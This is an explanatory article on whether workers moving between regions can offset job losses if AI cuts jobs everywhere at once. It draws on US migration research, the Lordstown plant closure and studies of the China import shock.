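# Can moving for work still absorb job losses if AI displaces workers everywhere at once?

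## How moving absorbs job losses, and why it needs somewhere better to go

When employers in one part of a country cut jobs, some of the people who lose them move to places where employers are still hiring. Economists have long considered this movement one of the main ways a large labor market recovers from local downturns. Most of their evidence comes from the United States, where roughly 3 percent of people change state each year, according to tax records used in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Foschi, House and colleagues, 2025). Moving helps only if jobs are easier to find, or better paid, in the new place. Artificial intelligence (AI) puts that condition in doubt, because a program that can do a clerk's work in one city can do it in every other city, and employers everywhere might cut jobs at about the same time.

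Workers who lose their jobs can move to new ones when other places are still hiring, as many did after General Motors (GM) built its last Chevrolet Cruze at Lordstown, Ohio, in March 2019. The plant's 1,600 workers had to choose whether to accept a transfer to another GM factory. Some had enough seniority to retire and a few started new careers, but many went to plants as far away as Texas, Tennessee and Missouri, the Associated Press reported in *GM workers still unsettled 2 years after Lordstown plant closed* (2021). GM could offer transfers because car buyers had switched from sedans to trucks. It had too many people building sedans and could not build pickups fast enough, so it was adding 1,000 jobs at Flint, Michigan, and expected 2,700 openings across its busier plants by early 2020, according to The Daily Star's *Far-flung job offers pose tough choices for GM Ohio workers*.

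Moving was hard even for workers with a job waiting. Reuters reported in *At shuttered Ohio plant, workers still hope for new GM vehicle* that about 450 workers had not taken a transfer six months after the Lordstown plant built its last Cruze, many because they did not want to uproot their families. Most other jobs nearby paid less. One man who transferred rented an apartment in Lansing, Michigan, on top of his mortgage in Ohio, and quit after six months of travelling between the two. A former president of the local union told the Associated Press that about 40 percent of those who transferred still had their families in Ohio or had kept their houses there.

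If the truck plants had also been cutting jobs that spring, the Lordstown workers would have had nowhere to transfer to. Customer service workers may be closer to that situation. In July 2026, Uber cut 10 percent of its customer service team, which works across a global network, in favor of AI (Moon, 2026, *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*). Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts call center headcount worldwide at 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. However, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes overseas call center employment as still growing fast, and quotes an economist who thinks AI is fueling the industry's expansion.

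### Places, shocks and exposure

A local labor market is an area where people can change jobs without moving. US researchers often define it as a commuting zone, a group of counties where people both live and work. Foschi and colleagues use 721 of these zones, which average four counties each.

Displacement means losing a job because the employer cut or closed the work, not because of anything the worker did or chose. The official US count, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. By that count, employers displaced 7.4 million people between 2023 and 2025, and 3.3 million of them had held their jobs for at least three years.

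A labor demand shock is a change in how many workers employers want at given wages, caused by something other than the workers' own choices. A localized shock, like the one in Lordstown, hits a few places hard and the rest lightly or not at all, while a diffuse shock hits most places about equally at the same time. Most real shocks fall between the two.

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. *AI versus the China Shock*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US research organization, counts a task as exposed if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half. About a quarter of American workers are in occupations where at least half of the tasks meet that test, and fewer than 1 percent are in occupations where 90 percent do. These figures don't predict job loss, because an occupation can survive with a different mix of tasks,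 and employment in it can rise if cheaper output attracts enough extra customers. EIG found no evidence on how large a share of a job's tasks AI must take over before the job is at risk.

### What a displaced worker can do

The easiest option after losing a job is usually to find similar work nearby. When JPMorgan Chase announced in June 2026 that it was closing a call center in Plano, Texas, and laying off 244 people, it had more than 800 open positions in Plano and said it was trying to redeploy the workers (Sunil 2026, *JPMorgan Chase to lay off 244 workers*). The bank attributed the closure to consolidation, not AI. Workers can also move to another labor market, change occupation, keep looking while they wait for demand to recover, or leave the labor force, neither working nor looking for work. They can combine these options, such as by moving to take up a different occupation.

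In January 2026, 66.1 percent of the long-tenured workers displaced over the previous three years had jobs again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent were out of the labor force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The reemployed group includes both people who found similar work nearby and people who moved or changed occupation.

For a whole region, Foschi and colleagues split employment into three factors:

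employment = (1 − unemployment rate) × labor force participation rate × population

If a region loses 5 percent of its employment, some combination of higher unemployment, lower labor force participation and lower population must account for the whole loss. Changes in population count as migration in this formula because births and deaths respond little to the business cycle. Changes of occupation are not included, since a cook who becomes a driver in the same town still has a job.

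Over time, migration can absorb much of a local gain or loss of jobs. Detroit had more than 1.8 million residents in 1950 and 640,000 in 2020, after decades of decline in the American car industry. The population of Williston, North Dakota, nearly doubled in the ten years to 2020 because an oil boom drew workers in. But moves within the country don't change its total population. When national employment falls, more people must therefore be unemployed or out of the labor force, unless people emigrate or fewer arrive from abroad.

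### When people stop moving

The standard account of regional adjustment goes back to the economists Sherwin Rosen and Jennifer Roback, who wrote around 1980. People keep leaving weak places for stronger ones until the next person who might go would gain nothing by it. Economists call this state spatial equilibrium. Moretti (2010), in *Local Labor Markets*, writes the value to worker i of living in city c as

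U(i,c) = w(c) − r(c) + A(c) + e(i,c)

where w is the wage, r is the cost of housing, A is the worth of local amenities, and e is the worker's personal attachment to the place, for example because of family there.

Suppose demand for labor drops in one city. Wages or the chances of finding a job fall, and the people least attached to the city leave first. Rents then fall there, which makes staying a little easier, and rise in the city they move to. People stop moving when the worker closest to leaving is indifferent between the two cities. In the original version of this model, all workers are alike, so everyone is then indifferent. Moretti lets attachments differ, so people strongly attached to the losing city may stay and be worse off than before.

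Housing makes the process lopsided. A growing city can build, but a shrinking one keeps the houses it has, at least for some years, so rents there may fall a long way. Some people even move toward weak labor markets because living there is cheap, as Yagan (2014) notes in *Moving to Opportunity?*

Moretti also works out how many people move if productivity rises by an amount Δ in city b and does not change in city a:

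movers from a to b = N × Δ / (N × (k_a + k_b) + 2s)

Here N is the total workforce, k_a and k_b measure how steeply housing costs rise as each city grows, and s measures the strength of personal attachments. Fewer people move when attachments are strong or housing is scarce. If a shock hits both cities at once, changing productivity by Δ_a in city a and Δ_b in city b, the Δ in the numerator becomes Δ_b − Δ_a. If productivity falls equally in both, the difference is zero and nobody moves, although workers in both cities are poorer.

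This is a model of the long run, and Moretti warns that it probably describes year-to-year adjustment badly. Yagan looks at shorter periods with a model of two cities, Phoenix and San Antonio, in which moving can be costly and a lottery decides who gets the limited number of jobs. If nobody can move and rents stay fixed, each city's residents bear all of their own city's shock. Over a few years, the outcome depends on who moves. If people in Phoenix can apply for jobs in San Antonio and leave once they have an offer, the two groups of residents can end up sharing the loss equally. But the movers might all be people who would have a job in either city, such as staff changing offices within a firm that the shock did not affect. Many people would then move without any benefit to the jobless, so a high migration rate is weak evidence that displaced workers are escaping the shock.

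### The decision to move, and the part of a shock it can spread

For a single worker the choice comes down to a comparison. Moving pays if the expected gain in earnings, added up over the years it will last, exceeds the cost of moving:

(p_B × w_B − p_A × w_A) × T > C

where p is the chance of having a job in each place, w is the yearly wage, T is the number of years and C is the cost. This is a simplification. It ignores rents and amenities, and it treats a dollar in ten years' time as worth a dollar today. Earnings do matter to real movers, though. Kennan and Walker, in *The Effect of Expected Income on Individual Migration Decisions*, followed white American men with a high school education and found that income prospects had a substantial influence on whether they moved between states.

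The left side of the rule contains only a gap between two places, and so it helps to write each place's shock as a sum:

shock in place i = common component + local component of i

The common component is the average change across all places. The local component is the difference between one place and that average, so local components average out to zero. (Much of the research on regional adjustment deals with the local part alone, including Blanchard and Katz (1992), in *Regional Evolutions*, who measured the growth of US states against the national average.)

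Yagan reports that between 2006 and 2011, employment per person fell by 10 percent in Phoenix and 4 percent in San Antonio, against an average fall of 6 percent. The common component was therefore −6 in both cities, while the local component was −4 in Phoenix and +2 in San Antonio. If people could move freely across the country but the number of jobs in each city stayed the same, moving could at most even out the losses, leaving the 2006 residents of both cities with the average loss of 6 percent. That would help people from Phoenix and hurt people from San Antonio, without reducing the common loss. In practice, moving offset little of even the local component. Migratory insurance, the share of a place's own employment shock that its original residents avoid because some of them move, was only 7 percent in those years.

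Moving can also reduce the total loss, as well as spread it, when movers fill jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty. Some of the Lordstown workers who transferred to truck plants may have filled such jobs. But when demand falls in many places at once, there are fewer vacancies everywhere.

### Two towns

An example with illustrative numbers shows the difference. Towns A and B each have 1,000 workers. In both towns, a job pays $50,000 a year and a worker has an 80 percent chance of holding one. Moving costs $20,000. Expected earnings are $40,000 a year in either town, so nobody has a financial reason to move. Then demand for labor falls.

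| Case | Job chance in A | Job chance in B | Yearly gain from moving to B | Years to repay the move | Job chance in both towns after free movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A falls | 70% | 80% | $5,000 | 4 | 75% |
| A falls, B falls by half as much | 70% | 75% | $2,500 | 8 | 72.5% |
| Both fall equally | 70% | 70% | $0 | never | 70% |

In every row, a worker in A has lost $5,000 a year in expected earnings, and the rows differ only in how much of that loss a move can recover. A worker with six years left before retirement should move if only A has fallen, but stay if B has fallen by half as much. The gap between A and B also has to last, because even in the most favorable case a move does not pay for itself if A is likely to recover within three years.

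The last column shows what happens when many people move, assuming that moving is free and the number of jobs in each town stays the same. If only A loses jobs, A has 700 jobs and B has 800, for a total of 1,500 jobs for 2,000 workers. Once about 67 people have moved from A to B, the chance of a job is 75 percent in both towns, up five points for the people of A and down five points for the people of B. If both towns fall to 700 jobs, there are 1,400 jobs for 2,000 workers, and the average chance is 70 percent no matter how the workers are split between the towns.

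A moving cost of $20,000 is also very low compared with research estimates. In *Labor Market Frictions and Moving Costs of the Employed and Unemployed*, Ransom (2022) estimated that the average cost for white American men without a college degree was around $400,000 in present value, in 2000 dollars. The fixed part, before distance and age add to it, was $105,000 to $140,000. At a gain of $5,000 a year, even $105,000 would take 21 years to recover.

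These sums cover more than a moving company's bill, including the price people put on leaving friends and family. They are so high mainly because people's actual moves are only weakly related to expected earnings. They also describe an average person forced to go to an arbitrary place at an arbitrary time, whereas people who really move tend to choose a time and place that suit them, at a much lower cost. *How To Interpret Moving Costs* goes further and argues that such averages depend on seemingly innocuous modeling choices. The true cost for a displaced worker who is thinking of leaving is probably well below $400,000, but for many people it must be more than $20,000, or the Lordstown workers would have found their decision easier.

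Whether workers already have a job also affects whether they move. In Ransom's model, workers who leave a job to move are about 20 percentage points less likely to have one afterwards than those who stay, while people without a job find one about as easily whether they move or not. In his simulations of young workers, a local downturn therefore makes the unemployed more likely to leave and the employed more likely to stay. The employed are less inclined to stay in a nationwide downturn than in a local one.

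### When a move gives access to different work

The two-town example treats all jobs as interchangeable, but AI is unlikely to affect them all alike. Moretti observes that shocks to a whole labor market are "rarely geographically uniform", because industries cluster. In his example, a nationwide rise in the productivity of skilled software workers raises demand for labor far more in San Jose than in Phoenix. If software firms everywhere needed fewer programmers, San Jose would lose more than most cities, and some of its programmers could gain by leaving.

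Two towns that lose the same number of jobs can also differ in the work that remains. Suppose the chance of an office job has fallen to 70 percent in both A and B, but hospitals in B are hiring, and an office worker from A who can do hospital work would have an 80 percent chance of a job there. If the hospital job pays $50,000, moving raises expected earnings by $5,000 a year and recovers its cost in four years, the same as when the chance of a job had fallen only in A. If it pays $45,000, expected earnings are $36,000 in B against $35,000 in A, and recovering the cost takes 20 years. Below $43,750, there is no gain. The value of the move therefore depends on how well the worker can change occupation, and at what pay. It also depends on whether hospitals in A are hiring, because if they are, the worker can change occupation without moving.

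It is hard to know how much AI will limit moves of this kind. On EIG's measure, the ten most exposed commuting zones have only about 1.2 times the average exposure to AI, compared with 5.8 times for Chinese import competition. EIG sees this evenness as a reason to worry less, because a place can absorb a small loss more easily than a large one. Two zones with the same average exposure may still have quite different mixes of occupations.

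## Do people move after local job losses?

In 1987 the unemployment rate in Massachusetts was 3.2 percent, three points below the national rate. Four years later it was 9.0 percent, more than two points above the national rate. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz opened *Regional Evolutions* with this reversal and asked how a typical state gets back to normal after such a slump. They concluded that workers leave until unemployment is no longer unusually high. Most later researchers agree that population shifts away from places that lose jobs, but they disagree about how many people leave, how soon they go, and whether those places ever recover.

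### The classic result

Blanchard and Katz tracked each state's employment, unemployment and labor force participation relative to the national average. When a state's employment fell unexpectedly, they assumed it was because employers wanted fewer workers. They then used a vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from the recent past of all of them, to trace what usually happened next.

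For every 100 jobs a state lost in the first year, about 30 more people were unemployed and 5 fewer were in the labor force. The other 65 workers, on balance, must have left the state. Employment kept falling for four years, until the loss was about twice as large as in the first year, and then only partly recovered. Unemployment and participation returned to normal after five to seven years. By then the state had fewer jobs than before and correspondingly fewer people.

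Wages fell too, and took about ten years to recover. But housing also became cheaper, so what people could buy with their wages changed little. Blanchard and Katz concluded that people moved mainly because of unemployment, and less because of pay.

The first-year figure of 65 is probably too high. Blanchard and Katz attributed to migration any job losses that changes in unemployment and participation didn't explain, rather than counting movers, and they measured employment by the number of jobs in the state. If a New Jersey resident loses a job in New York, New York has one fewer job, even though nobody has moved. The same is true when someone gives up a second job. Foschi and colleagues point out that when Blanchard and Katz used a household survey instead of job counts, the part they attributed to migration shrank by 40 percent.

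It is also hard to tell whether a fall in employment began with employers cutting jobs or with workers leaving. If an unusually large number of people leave a state for better jobs elsewhere, its employment and population both fall, and the model would attribute their departure to job losses in the state.

### Measuring a shock that workers did not cause

Most later studies deal with this problem by using a shift-share measure, also called a Bartik measure after the economist Timothy Bartik. It predicts a place's employment growth from the industries it has:

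predicted growth in place i = sum over all industries j of (share of i's jobs in industry j × growth of industry j in the rest of the country)

Suppose car making provides 20 percent of a region's jobs. In the rest of the country, employment in car making falls by 10 percent while employment in everything else grows by 1 percent. The predicted change in the region's employment is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 1 = −1.2 percent. Local decisions to retire or move away have little effect on car industry employment elsewhere, so a predicted fall points to employers as the cause. But the method doesn't fully separate employers' decisions from workers'. If air conditioning draws people to both Arizona and Texas, the industries common in those two states will grow, and researchers may mistake the arrival of workers for a rise in demand for them.

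Researchers then compare places in the same year, which removes the common component of the shocks. If AI reduced employment in every industry by 5 percent, the formula would give −5 percent for every place, leaving no differences to study. The common component is usually large. Blanchard and Katz calculated that between 1948 and 1990 national employment growth explained about two-thirds of the year-to-year variation in the average state's employment growth.

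### Unemployment first, migration later

Foschi and colleagues applied the shift-share measure to shocks between 1976 and 2016. They started from the formula that splits employment into unemployment, participation and population. In growth rates, the product becomes a sum:

growth in employment = growth in (1 − unemployment rate) + growth in participation rate + growth in population

The sum is exact for changes in logarithms and nearly exact for small percentage changes. They estimated how much a shock changed each term and divided each estimate by the change in employment. For example, if employment fell by 3 percent and population by 2 percent, migration would account for two-thirds of the loss.

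| Percent of the employment change due to | Unemployment | Participation | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, first year | 82 | 4 | 14 |
| States, after five years | 24 | 15 | 61 |
| Commuting zones, first year | 56 | 33 | 11 |
| Commuting zones, after five years | 9 | 34 | 57 |

In the first year, hardly anyone moves, and most of the loss appears as unemployment. After five years, migration accounts for about 60 percent of the loss. This supports Blanchard and Katz on the importance of migration but not on its speed. The unemployment rate can also mislead. In commuting zones, unemployment accounts for only 9 percent of the lost employment after five years, but people who are neither working nor looking for work account for another 34 percent.

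These shares describe a region's total employment, so they do not mean that 60 of every 100 displaced workers moved away. "Most workers remain in place, even in bad times," Foschi and colleagues write.

They also studied three other sources of local shocks. After five years, migration accounted for 68 percent of the employment change when military spending in a state rose or fell, 62 percent when house prices collapsed, and 52 percent when Chinese imports increased. The import estimate has a standard error of 34 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or close to 100 percent. When they measured military spending by metropolitan area instead of by state, migration accounted for only 9 percent.

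In the first year, a negative shock reduced a state's employment more than twice as much as a positive shock of the same size increased it, mostly through higher unemployment. The difference had disappeared after five years.

### Do Americans move less than they used to?

The share of Americans who move to another state each year fell from the mid-1970s until the early 2000s and has been roughly stable since. Economists have suggested several causes. One is that housing in cities with well-paid jobs has become so expensive that a low-paid worker may gain nothing by moving there. Another is that homeowners usually have to give up a cheap fixed-rate mortgage when they sell, so some stay put. This mortgage lock-in matters most after interest rates have risen, as they did in 2022, so it doesn't explain much of the decline in the 1980s and 1990s, when rates were mostly falling.

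A third possible reason for the fall in migration is that regions have become more alike. As manufacturing gave way to services, the mix of industries in different parts of the country became much more similar between 1969 and 1991. People have less reason to move if the next state offers the same jobs at the same pay. This would not mean that people had become less able to move, but it would mean that a blow to one industry now reaches more places at once.

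Migration can respond strongly to job losses even when its overall rate is low, because most people move for other reasons. Moves within the same state make up 56 percent of moves between counties, but only a quarter of the migration response to labor demand.

Foschi and colleagues repeated their estimates for successive ten-year periods starting in 1946. They found no lasting decline in the share of employment changes that migration accounts for. The population response shrank for a while. A shock that initially changed employment by about 1 percent changed a state's population over five years by more than 2 percent between 1976 and 1990, but by only about half a percent between 1990 and 2007. However, shocks had also become shorter-lived, so employment changed less as well. Comparing only population in those two periods would therefore wrongly suggest that Americans had stopped responding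 to shocks.

The economist Brian Kovak, who discussed the work of Foschi and colleagues at a conference in March 2025, doubts that a constant share settles the matter. In a simple model of local labor markets, he shows that

migration share = η / (η + ε)

where η measures how strongly a place's population responds to real wages there, and ε measures how strongly its residents' willingness to work responds. If η is 3 and ε is 2, the share is 60 percent. If both fall by half, the share is still 60 percent, although people have become much less inclined to move for a better wage. Kovak suggests that an aging population or better home entertainment could reduce both. The finding of Foschi and colleagues is therefore that migration has kept its importance relative to the other adjustments. People could still have become less responsive in every way.

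Kovak's other concern is how to treat growth that was already under way. Arizona, Florida and Nevada grew about 2 percent a year faster than the country for decades. If a slump cuts Nevada's population growth from 3 percent to 1 percent, the state is still growing faster than most, and a simple comparison with other states will miss the slowdown. Foschi and colleagues therefore measure each state against its own long-run average. This is sensible, but it assumes the state would otherwise have kept growing as before, and Kovak thinks the results depend heavily on this assumption. In his example from research on Chinese imports, changing the adjustment for earlier trends reduced the estimated long-run loss of residents aged 25 to 39 by 32 percent, and leaving the adjustment out reduced the estimate by 47 percent.

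### Places that do not recover

Hershbein and Stuart (2020), in *The Evolution of Local Labor Markets After Recessions*, reach a gloomier conclusion than Blanchard and Katz. They compared areas that lost many jobs in the recessions from 1973 to 2009 with areas that lost few. A metropolitan area whose employment fell by 10 percent more than another's during a recession was still 11 percent behind nearly a decade after the recession's low point, according to the American Economic Association's summary of their work, *The distributional consequences of recessions* (2024). Ten percent is roughly the gap in job losses between hard-hit and lightly hit areas in the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009.

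Hershbein and Stuart, like Blanchard and Katz, found that the lost jobs did not come back, but the two studies disagree about population. Hershbein and Stuart found that population fell by less than employment, so the employment-to-population ratio, the share of the population with a job, stayed low. Earnings per worker also stayed low, and the lowest earners lost the most.

Hershbein and Stuart think earlier studies found a full recovery partly because of their method. A vector autoregression estimated on a short run of data tends to exaggerate how quickly places return to normal, and Blanchard and Katz could estimate their model with labor force participation only over the years 1978 to 1990. Hershbein and Stuart instead measured the gap between harder-hit and other areas in each year after a recession. They found lasting gaps after the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s too, so the lack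 of recovery is not new.

Foschi and colleagues are closer to this view than their emphasis on migration suggests. If employment stays 11 percent lower and migration accounts for 60 percent of that, population falls by 6.6 percent, which leaves the employment-to-population ratio almost 5 percent below where it would have been. Migration can be the main adjustment even if many of the people who stay remain out of work.

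### Fewer arrivals or more departures

A place can lose population because more people leave or because fewer arrive. Suppose 5,000 people normally leave a city each year and 5,000 move in. If a downturn cuts arrivals to 4,000, the city shrinks by 1,000 people a year even though departures haven't risen.

After local job losses, an area's population falls mostly because fewer people move in. Foschi and colleagues found that changes in arrivals explained more of the population response than changes in departures, in good times and bad. Hershbein and Stuart also traced the lower population of hard-hit areas mainly to fewer people moving in, especially young people. Hershbein told the AEA that these areas grow older as a result and produce fewer new businesses.

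When fewer newcomers arrive, displaced workers already in the city face less competition for the remaining jobs, but they are still in a weak labor market. The people who avoided that market are those who had planned to move there and went somewhere else. This is one reason migratory insurance can be low even where population responds strongly.

### Why people respond to some shocks and not others

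Studies of different shocks have reached very different answers about whether people move. To make the main shocks comparable, Bassler, Rinz and colleagues (2026), in *A Shock by Any Other Name?*, measured each one yearly for the same commuting zones from 1994 to 2016. They tracked migration through the tax records of people aged 25 to 55 who filed regularly, then estimated the effect of a shock of typical size (one standard deviation).

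A favorable shift-share shock raised employment by about 2.7 percent. In the same year, it increased arrivals by about 5 percent of their usual rate and reduced departures by about 3 percent. Over five years, arrivals were still 3 percent higher. The severity of the Great Recession had a very similar effect on arrivals. Trade had no detectable effect on arrivals, whether measured by imports from China, exports or a change in tariff policy. For yearly import and export shocks, the estimates rule out any effect on departures larger than 0.4 percent of the usual rate.

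A typical import shock changed a zone's total employment by only 0.06 percent, and a typical export shock by 0.2 percent. When Bassler and colleagues converted all the shocks into their effects on employment, almost none of the trade shocks were large. If total employment in a zone barely changes, few people have a reason to move away or to stop moving in, so the weak migration response to trade shocks doesn't show that factory workers refuse to move.

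But yearly measures may miss a loss that builds up slowly. When Foschi and colleagues treated the growth in Chinese imports between 2000 and 2012 as a single shock, they found that a heavily exposed zone had lost about 2.25 percent more of its employment by 2019 than a lightly exposed one. They also found that migration's share of the loss rose to more than 80 percent in the long run. These results don't show what happened to individual workers in those zones. The tax records are also incomplete, because Bassler and colleagues left out people who often do not file, probably including many who were out of work for a long time.

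Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022), in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, compared the effects of Chinese imports and industrial robots, which are used mostly in manufacturing. Both reduced manufacturing employment in the commuting zones most exposed to them between 1990 and 2015, but only robots slowed population growth. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered growth by 0.78 percentage points a decade, compared with average growth of 9.3 percent. Growth slowed because fewer people moved in, with almost four fewer working-age arrivals for each additional robot. Departures did not rise.

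The researchers propose that robots and Chinese imports affected migration differently because they had different effects on other jobs in the area. Where factories installed robots, employment also fell in retail and in business and professional services. Losses from imports stayed within manufacturing, and in zones with a large service sector, imports led to job growth in other industries. People who might have moved in for an office job therefore had a reason to avoid a zone that used robots, but not one exposed to imports. Highly skilled people, who held many of the affected service jobs, responded more than twice as strongly to robots as less skilled people did. Consistent with this explanation, robots reduced population growth only in zones whose neighbors had many highly skilled residents who might otherwise have moved in.

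This is good evidence that the number of factory jobs lost is a poor guide to how many people will move. The size of the robot effect is less certain, because earlier research on the same shock produced imprecise estimates of population loss that varied across specifications. Faber and colleagues expect AI to affect highly skilled work. They suggest that the mobility of skilled people could even out the resulting job losses between places, so AI's effects might differ from those of imports or robots.

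Departures seem to matter most after mass layoffs. In *Locate Your Nearest Exit*, Foote, Grosz and Stevens (2019) looked at four ways the local labor force can shrink after a mass layoff: people moving away, fewer people moving in, retirement, and enrollment in disability insurance. Together these explained more than half of the reduction over about two decades, and people moving away explained the most. Migration mattered much less during and after the Great Recession.

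The findings may differ from those of the other studies because the jobs were lost in different ways. A plant closure, like the one at Lordstown, gives a particular group of people a sudden reason to leave. When an industry shrinks by hiring fewer people, its existing workers have no such reason to leave, but outsiders have a reason not to come. If AI mainly reduces hiring, a drop in people moving in is more likely than a rise in people moving out.

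### Who moves

Young adults respond most to local job losses. Foschi and colleagues report the strongest response at ages 20 to 35 in their summary, but at 25 to 39 in their detailed results. They found no clear difference between men and women. Young workers have more years to earn back the cost of a move, and are less likely to own a house or have children in school.

Bassler and colleagues found something similar after shift-share shocks. Arrivals aged 25 to 35 responded about twice as strongly as those aged 45 to 55, although the data could not rule out that the two groups responded equally. Foreign-born people also responded about twice as strongly as people born in the United States. The age pattern reversed after the Great Recession, but they advise caution because several of the underlying estimates have an implausible sign.

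After five years, migration also accounted for more of the employment change in counties where many adults have been to college (62 percent) than in other counties (49 percent). The gap was wider between richer counties (64 percent) and poorer ones (45 percent), and the figures for urban and rural counties were 55 and 42 percent. These are averages for whole counties, so they do not prove that the graduates moved, but they are consistent with what Faber and colleagues found for skilled workers. Migration helps least in poor and rural places, where people on low incomes have the most to lose from a local slump.

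Where people live also affects their realistic options after losing a job. *The Geography of Worker Adaptation to Unanticipated Job Losses* follows workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in five Great Lakes states during the Great Recession. Nearby job opportunities and housing costs both affected whether they found stable work again, either in the same metropolitan area or in a different one.

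### When the likely destinations are losing jobs too

Ohio and Michigan both make cars, and many people move between them. When demand for cars drops, unemployment rises in both states, so workers in either one have little reason to move to the other. A researcher who looks only at Michigan will see people staying despite heavy job losses and may conclude that they are immobile.

To test how much this matters, Foschi and colleagues calculated employment growth in the states that each state's movers usually go to or come from, weighted by how many people move. Strong growth in those partner states reduced a state's net migration by slightly more than equally strong growth at home increased it, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the two effects differ in size. If they are equal, and growth is 4 percent lower both at home and in the partner states, net migration does not change,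 as the simple theory of moving predicts.

Taking the partner states into account raised migration's five-year share only from 61 to 67 percent, because those states rarely had severe shocks at the same time. After Foschi and colleagues removed the national average, the partner states' combined shocks were typically a sixth as large as a state's own. A Michigan worker, for example, could usually find a state where demand had held up better. The 61 percent figure comes from decades when this was normally possible, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a shock that hits most states about equally.

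The evidence for smaller areas is less consistent. Kovak expects the problem to be worse there because neighboring counties tend to have similar economies. But when Bassler and colleagues added shocks in other commuting zones to their estimates, shift-share shocks elsewhere had no clear effect on departures. Stronger export demand elsewhere went with fewer departures, the opposite of what we would expect. The estimates for arrivals also tended to have the wrong sign, though few were statistically significant. Bassler and colleagues suggest this may reflect the business cycle, since Americans move more when the whole economy is doing well.

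## What Chinese import competition did to places and to workers

The growth of Chinese imports is probably the best-measured localized shock to American workers. It began outside the country and hit factory towns in the Southeast and Midwest much harder than most other places. Government records show where individual workers were employed during almost two decades afterwards. People in those towns could have moved to regions that the imports barely affected, so if moving helps workers recover from local job losses, it should have helped here.

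Between 1991 and 2007, the share of American spending on goods that went to Chinese products rose from 0.6 to 4.6 percent, with faster growth after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Over roughly the same period, the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent. Economists had mostly expected trade with low-wage countries to have modest effects, partly because they assumed that workers would spread the losses thinly by moving between industries and regions.

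### Measuring a place's exposure

Economists measure exposure with a version of the shift-share formula. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *Trading Places*, define it as

exposure of place i = sum over all manufacturing industries j of (share of i's jobs in industry j × growth of Chinese imports in industry j, as a percentage of US spending on that industry's products)

Suppose a commuting zone has 5 percent of its jobs in furniture making and 10 percent in food processing. If Chinese furniture imports grow by an amount equal to 20 percent of US spending on furniture, and Chinese food imports by only 1 percent of US spending on food, the zone's exposure is 0.05 × 20 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.1 percentage points. Between 2000 and 2012, exposure was 1.17 points per decade for a zone at the 75th percentile and 0.51 for one at the 25th.

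In this example, nearly all the exposure comes from furniture, although food processing employs twice as many people. Two towns with the same number of factory workers can therefore have very different exposure. Manufacturing's share of local employment explains only about a quarter of the differences in exposure between zones.

Imports can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with China. If Americans start buying more furniture, both imports and domestic furniture jobs may grow, which would hide the damage from competition. The estimates therefore use only the part of import growth predicted by Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If sales of Chinese furniture rise in all of these countries at once, the cause is probably in China, where economic reforms had made factories far more productive. The method is weaker if demand for the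 same products rose in all the rich countries together, in which case the estimates would tend to understate the harm.

### The first results

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, showed that trade harmed workers through job losses as well as wages, and that the job losses stayed in particular places. At the time, most economists still thought about the harm in terms of wages. From 2000 to 2007, manufacturing employment fell by 4.5 percent more in a commuting zone heavily exposed to Chinese imports than in a lightly exposed one. The employment-to-population ratio fell by 0.8 percentage points more, and average weekly earnings by 0.8 percent more. They calculated that Chinese competition explained a quarter of the national decline in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

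Research found no significant change in population in the places exposed to Chinese import competition. Many people who stayed came to rely on public benefits, especially disability insurance. In these places, the dollar increase in disability payments per resident was more than thirty times the increase in payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal program for people who lose their jobs to trade. Most people who start receiving disability insurance continue until they retire or die, so many of them probably never worked again.

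But Autor and colleagues compared local averages at different dates rather than following the same people, so they could not tell whether the people out of work in 2007 were the ones who had lost factory jobs, or how those who had moved away were doing.

### The jobs came back

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) links earnings records from 43 states to census and tax data. The linked data show the place, industry and pay of the main job of nearly every private-sector employee aged 18 to 64 in each year from 2000 to 2019. The paper measures how the number of jobs in each zone changed, regardless of who held them, and separately tracks what happened to the people who had worked there in 2000.

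In what follows, an "exposed zone" is one standard deviation more exposed to Chinese import competition than the average zone, and every figure is the estimated effect of that extra exposure, given as a difference from the average zone.

| Effect in an exposed zone | 2000 to 2010 | 2000 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, per 1,000 working-age residents in 2000 | −8.4 | −13.8 |
| Other jobs, per 1,000 working-age residents in 2000 | +5.2 | +34.9 |
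| All jobs, per 1,000 working-age residents in 2000 | −3.2 | +21.1 |
| Employment-to-population ratio, in percentage points | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Manufacturing never recovered. A loss of 13.8 manufacturing jobs per 1,000 working-age adults is about 13 percent of the national level in 2000, which was about 106 per 1,000. Other industries grew slowly at first, and then so quickly that by 2019 exposed zones had gained more jobs overall than the average zone. All of this gain came after 2010.

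The employment-to-population ratio still fell, because the population grew faster than the number of jobs. The working-age population of an exposed zone grew by about 5 percent more than average, or 50 extra people per 1,000. About 75 percent of working-age adults had jobs in 2000, so keeping the ratio steady would have taken about 37 extra jobs, but the zone gained 21.

This explanation depends on how the researchers treat earlier population trends, the problem Kovak raised about other migration studies. When Autor and colleagues adjusted for population growth between 1970 and 1990, their estimate of the extra growth fell from 5 to 3 percent. A zone would then need only about 22 extra jobs, almost exactly the number it got, although the same adjustment might also have reduced the estimated job gains. The fall in the employment rate is statistically significant by 2010 but not by 2019, so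 it is fairly certain that exposed places had lower employment rates after one decade and less certain that they still did after two.

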